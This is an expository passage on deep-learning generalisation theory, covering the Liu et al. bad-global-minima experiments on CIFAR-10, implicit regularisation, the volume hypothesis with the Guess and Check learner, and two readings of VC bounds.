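An early experiment shows how much tie-breaking can matter at such sample sizes. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained four architectures on several image collections by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Some runs started from random weights. In the others, they first trained the network to fit random labels on copies of the training images with some pixels set to zero, then trained it on the original images with the correct labels.

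Both kinds of run usually reached 100% accuracy on the training images. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the average accuracy on new images over five runs was:

| Training on the correct labels | From random weights | From weights fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With altered copies of images (data augmentation) | 93.4% | 89.4% |
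| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Every entry corresponds to a training accuracy of at least 99.99%, so differences in how well the models fit the training data cannot explain the spread from 56.0% to 95.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the two starting points led to gaps of up to 40 percentage points under plain SGD.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved. Plain SGD on ResNet18 changed the weights by only about 20% in relative terms when it started from weights fitted to random labels, compared with 95% from a random start. From the bad starting point, it found a nearby solution that fitted the correct labels and kept much of the initial weights. With all three additions, the weights moved much further and the starting point no longer mattered.

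### Which minimiser training selects

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, uses "implicit regularisation" to mean the preference among solutions that comes from the algorithm, the starting weights and the way the weights represent functions. This preference is known exactly for some simple problems. For linear classifiers on separable data, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to the separating hyperplane with the largest margin. The SVM uses the same rule to choose among separating hyperplanes, and that rule has an error bound without the logarithm.

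Recent work disagrees about how much gradient descent contributes to deep networks' performance on new data. According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, so a random choice among them would too. A learner called Guess and Check makes this random choice by drawing random weights until the network fits the training data.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, analysed Guess and Check for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. They proved that it does worse as the network gets wider, and that it can be inferior to gradient descent. It improves as the network gets deeper. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) looks for an explanation of generalisation in the model alone, and cites studies in which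 SGD's preferences did not help.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile earlier experiments in which random networks did worse than SGD with at most 32 training examples, but about as well or better with large samples. They restricted every weight to −1 or +1 and estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. They used three architectures, two image collections and 30, 300 or 600 training images. SGD's advantage over a random network that fits the training data perfectly generally shrank as the sample grew.

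These experiments are small, but Guess and Check also has a guarantee that does not involve d. Pakman and colleagues attribute the idea to earlier work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. Let p be the probability that one random draw of the weights computes the target function. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the learner stops within ln(2/δ)/p draws. A union bound over these draws shows that

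m ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(2/δ) + ln ln(2/δ))/ε

examples are enough. One of the networks has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 settings. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the union bound over all of them requires about 527,000 examples. If the target has p = 2^(−1,000), Guess and Check needs only about 7,000.

Whether p is that large depends on the target, which is unknown. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection to newer explanations of generalisation based on the simplicity of an individual network, such as its small weights or short description. Classical theory proves that a simple hypothesis class leads to good generalisation, but they argue that no theorem connects these properties of a network to low error on new data, so the newer explanations rely on an unproved assumption. The bound for Guess and Check is a theorem, but applying it to real images also requires an unproved assumption,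 that the true labelling has a large p.

### Two readings of the VC bounds

On one reading, VC bounds are uninformative about networks of this kind. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* concludes from the random-label experiments that the Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1, which makes the resulting bounds trivial. A practitioner with 50,000 images cannot use these bounds to estimate the likely error or choose a training method.

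On the other reading, the bounds are correct but describe the worst case over all distributions, including one in which the labels are random. A network that fits 50,000 random labels from ten categories has a sample error of 0 and a true error of 0.9. Any bound on the gap between the two that covers this case must be at least 0.9, so a sharper proof could not make the bound informative at this sample size.

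The second reading is right about the theorem, and the results of Liu and colleagues extend it to a fixed distribution. Their procedure uses only the training data and random choices, and it fits that data perfectly, so it behaves as an ERM learner. Its error on new CIFAR-10 images was 44%. Any guarantee that covers every ERM learner for this architecture must therefore allow an error of about 44%, even on this one distribution. The best training method in the same experiment had an error of 4.7%, and explaining the difference requires analysing how that method chooses among perfect fits.
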